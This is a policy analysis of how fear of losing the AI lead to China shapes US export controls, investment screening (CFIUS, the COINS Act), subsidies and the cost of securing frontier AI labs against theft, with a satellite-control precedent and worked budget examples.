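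Export controls also harm allies, who did not choose the policy. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, BIS admits to a lack of alignment with partners, especially on chip-making equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski write that after the June directive, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy. They advise these countries to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open models as a backup. Since Chinese companies make most of the best open models, a control meant to protect the American lead could push allies toward Chinese suppliers.

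Defenders of US policy can point out that the Netherlands has its own reasons to protect ASML, since Dutch intelligence has warned about Chinese theft. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, which originally would have banned all servicing of restricted machines. Both countries worry about theft, but they still have to decide who should pay for the response, and ASML would lose more under the act than most American companies.

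### The precedent of satellites

America similarly tightened export controls on satellites, another strategic industry. In 1995 and 1996 two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped to investigate. Critics alleged that their advice had helped China improve its rockets and missiles. Congress responded in the defence bill for 1999 by moving commercial satellites onto the munitions list, which made them much harder to export, even to allies. A House committee was still investigating at the time, and soon agreed with the critics.

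The alleged leak had enough substance that both companies, or their later owners, paid large settlements, but the export controls imposed in response were too broad. A European manufacturer began selling satellites advertised as free of American parts, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets, and American makers lost ground in the world market. A slump in telecoms spending around 2000 explains part of the decline. Meanwhile, China developed its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela.

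Market conditions favour export controls on AI chips more than they did on satellites. Satellite operators could buy a comparable product from Europe, but no company outside the United States sells a chip as good as Nvidia's best, and only ASML sells the machines needed to make one. The MATCH Act aims to keep foreign tool makers from filling the gap as the European satellite maker did. It can succeed only if allied governments cooperate, so their resentment is more damaging than it was in 1999.

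The satellite rules also show how long a mistaken export control can last. Congress did not let the president relax them until 2012, and most commercial satellites stayed on the munitions list until 2014, long after the damage to American manufacturers was clear. Sales to China remained banned throughout. The proposed ban on Blackwell chips has a minimum term of only 18 months, so lawmakers could review it much sooner.

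## How fear of losing the AI lead shapes investment policy

Governments that worry about losing their lead in AI also control investment and spend public money. These policies are based on different assumptions about foreign states, and only one depends heavily on how much AI those states try to steal.

| Policy | What it assumes | If states rarely tried to steal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening foreign investors | A stake in a company can give a rival state access to its technology | Still useful, because a stake gives legal access |
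| Limiting investment abroad | American money and advice help rivals build AI | Unaffected |
| Subsidising AI and chips | Rivals are catching up, by whatever means | Mostly unaffected |
| Protecting AI companies | States will try to steal or sabotage AI | Much harder to justify |

### Foreign money coming in

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, looks for national security risks in foreign purchases of American businesses. CFIUS describes the process in its annual report for 2025:

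1. The buyer and seller file a notice. Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can open a case itself, even after a deal has closed.
2. The committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take up to 45 more to investigate it.
3. It clears the deal, or agrees or imposes conditions that reduce the risk.
4. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order a sale.

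For simpler deals, the parties can file a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days.

The committee weighs the threat from the buyer, the weaknesses of the American business and the harm that could follow. A history of theft by the buyer's government increases the threat, but the committee can assess a deal without knowing whether states target AI more than chips.

Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of a business. This left out many venture capital deals, because venture investors usually buy minority stakes. Such stakes can still come with a board seat and a view of the company's technical plans. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a study for the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, Brown and Singh (2018) found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16% of American venture capital deals between 2015 and 2017,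 including deals in AI and robotics.

The study helped persuade Congress to widen the committee's powers in August 2018. CFIUS can now review a minority stake in a company with critical technology if the investor would get non-public technical information, a board seat or a say in important decisions. The study's percentages include any deal with a Chinese participant, however small the stake, so they measure opportunities to acquire technology rather than transfers. Brown and Singh also acknowledged that Chinese money went abroad for ordinary reasons, such as entering new markets and hedging against a fall in the yuan.

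Some of the best-known cases involve chip companies. In September 2017 President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, an investment firm with Chinese state backing, from buying the American chip maker Lattice for $1.3 billion. The White House's reasons included the possible transfer of intellectual property and the Chinese government's support for the purchase. In January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip-making assets it had bought from the American firm Emcore in 2024. HieFo had paid only about $3 million, so the government can consider even a small deal sensitive.

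Such orders are rare. The committee reviewed 207 full notices in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Investors abandoned seven deals after the committee either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions they rejected, and the president prohibited two deals. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, the most from any country, though some were repeat filings for the same deal. These figures exclude investors who never attempted a deal because they expected a refusal.

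Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) reports a surge in semiconductor and aerospace cases. The surge doesn't show that hostile states targeted those industries more, because investors from friendly countries also file. Japanese investors, for example, filed 23 notices and more short declarations than investors from any other country.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before they take more than a quarter of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Ministers can also block technology licences that don't involve buying a company. They first used the act to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Beijing company. Their stated concern was that the sensor could help build military capabilities,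 not that the company had tried to steal it.

### American money going out

Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese technology companies. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the law covers five sectors, which are semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules that would restrict AI investment much more.

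| | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banned AI investments | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if mainly on biological data), or intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Developers of any AI system |
| AI investments that investors must report | Developers of other systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots | Replaced by the ban |
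| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Other sectors | Chips and quantum technology | Adds hypersonic systems and biotechnology, and treats supercomputing as a separate sector |

The Treasury took comments on the proposal until 7 December 2026. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rule applies until then. The COINS Act will lapse seven years after it was enacted unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

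The current threshold for a ban is too high to cover some strong Chinese models. By the usual rule of thumb, the main stage of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. Based on computing power alone, an American investor could have bought a stake in Moonshot but would have had to report it. Rhodium Group explains that the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

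A flat ban solves that problem, but the proposed definition also covers anything that runs on an AI model, from software agents to industrial robots and driverless cars. When the US Treasury Department wrote the current rule in 2024, it rejected a ban on the whole AI sector because this would have cost the American economy much more than a narrower rule, and because it wanted to spare AI systems with only civilian uses. A maker of warehouse robots is unlikely to threaten America's lead in frontier AI, so the Treasury needs a better argument for including it than the one it gives for advanced models.

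The Treasury is concerned that American investors bring "intangible benefits" along with their money, such as management advice, contacts with talented people and a reputation that attracts other investors. This concern does not depend on China stealing anything. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

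A ban on American investment may not slow Chinese AI development much. DeepSeek's founder has said the company lacked chips rather than money, and the Treasury accepts that investors from other countries may replace Americans. The proposed rule also exempts many financial investments, including purchases of shares. A ban would hurt most where an American investor offers a young company something that others can't, such as help with hiring researchers abroad. It would have little effect on a company like Alibaba, which can fund AI development from its other businesses.

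The US outbound investment programme had received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In 2024 the Treasury had allowed for up to 318 a year. The low number could mean that the rule discouraged investors, that few had been interested or that some failed to report. Finding unreported deals takes staff. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new employees, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

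### Public money for the lead and its protection

Subsidies for chips and AI involve far larger sums. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for chip making and research, mainly because America depended on factories in East Asia. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion, most of it from that act, for a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. In May 2024 four senators proposed that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research and development, roughly ten times the level at the time, arguing that America needed the money to stay ahead.

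Theft weakens the case for funding public research more than the case for funding chip factories. If a rival can copy a new method within months, public research gives America a shorter lead for the same money. A chip factory is less exposed to theft, because a thief can take its process recipes but not the factory or its workforce.

Protecting AI companies would cost less than these subsidies, though SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would still be expensive. Some rough assumptions give an idea of its cost:

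- The American government's most thorough background checks cost around $6,000 each. Checking 5,000 employees would therefore cost about $30 million.
- A very large AI data centre costs about $50 billion, including its chips. If shielding, guards and special hardware added 5%, that would be another $2.5 billion.
- The company would also lose time. If the rules slowed its research by 10%, it would fall 1.2 months further behind its previous pace each year.

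The time lost to security might matter most to a government that wants to preserve its lead. Suppose a theft would wipe out a lead of eight months. Security that slows development by 1.2 months a year then protects the lead only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8). Such security would be easy to justify if a theft were likely, but impossible if the chance were only 5% to begin with, so the case for it depends heavily on how intensively states target AI.

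Thiergart and colleagues would limit how much data can leave the area that holds a model's weights, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also want chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a government that waited for proof of a major theft before paying for this work would get the protection too late.

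Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in security that companies "cannot justify commercially". Suppose a theft would cost a company $2 billion and the country $20 billion, and a $500 million security system would cut the chance of it by ten percentage points. The system would save the company an expected $200 million and the country an expected $2 billion, so the company would not buy it even though the country would benefit. The government would have good reason to intervene, but it could do so at no cost to taxpayers by requiring the company to buy the system.

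Cheaper measures should perhaps come first. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth for importance. Their top three measures for cost-effectiveness were a library of security guidance, standards for testing defences against simulated attacks, and incident response plans.

### Dividing a protection budget

Suppose a government has $100 million a year to protect frontier AI companies and chip makers from foreign theft. All the figures below are invented.

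| | Frontier AI | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 100 |
| Attempts a year | 20 | 180 |
| Attempts per company | 4 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a serious theft in a year | 20% | 50% |
| Damage from a serious theft | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Share of the loss that protection would prevent | 30% | 45% |

An official who allocates the money in proportion to the number of attempts gives AI 10% of it, because AI accounts for 20 of the 200 attempts. Allocating it in proportion to the rate per company raises AI's share to about 69% (4 ÷ 5.8).

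A third official divides the budget in proportion to the expected loss that protection would prevent. For AI this is 0.2 × $10 billion × 0.3, or $600 million a year. For chips it is 0.5 × $4 billion × 0.45, or $900 million a year. AI therefore gets 40% of the budget.

| Rule | AI | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | $10 million | $90 million |
| Attempts per company | $69 million | $31 million |
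| Preventable expected loss | $40 million | $60 million |

The expected-loss rule is the most sensible of these because it measures the losses the government is trying to avoid. But it needs the most guesswork, and its result can change a lot even when the number of attempts stays the same. If a stolen AI model could automate research and the damage rose to $40 billion, AI's share would rise to 73%. If protection could prevent only 5% of the loss from AI theft because the attackers were too skilled, AI's share would fall to 10%.

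Intensity still matters, because more attempts make a theft more likely. If attempts on AI companies doubled and the new ones were as dangerous as the old, the chance of at least one serious theft would rise from 20% to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). AI's share would then be about 55%. An official who knew only that attempts had doubled would know that AI should get more money, but not how much more.

Even the expected-loss rule can waste money if protection works only when every part is in place. An isolated network is of limited use if the company doesn't vet the people who work on it. If effective protection for the AI companies cost $60 million, giving them $40 million might achieve very little. The government would do better to find the other $20 million or spend the $40 million on protecting chip makers.

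### Who benefits from the framing

Critics object that companies use the fear of losing to China to get subsidies and avoid regulation. The $32 billion research target, for example, came from a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which stood to gain from a national effort in AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws and to keep them free to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that America could otherwise lose its lead to China. Four months later the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which promised to remove "onerous regulation".

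Defenders of the framing can fairly reply that a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. China is trying to catch up, and officials with no shares in AI companies worry about it too. The framing also leads to policies that companies dislike. Limits on investment in China cost American investors money, chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and SL5 would slow the companies it protected.

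The objection is less convincing when a company asks for strict security rules. Such rules would burden the company itself, so the request is some evidence that it believes in the threat, although a rich company may also hope that the rules will burden smaller rivals more. A company that asks for public money or weaker laws gives no such evidence. The argument for lighter regulation also conflicts with the claim that China steals heavily from American developers. If Chinese companies and spies can quickly copy what those developers produce, faster American progress speeds up China too, so a government that wants to keep its lead should insist on better security before it removes other rules.
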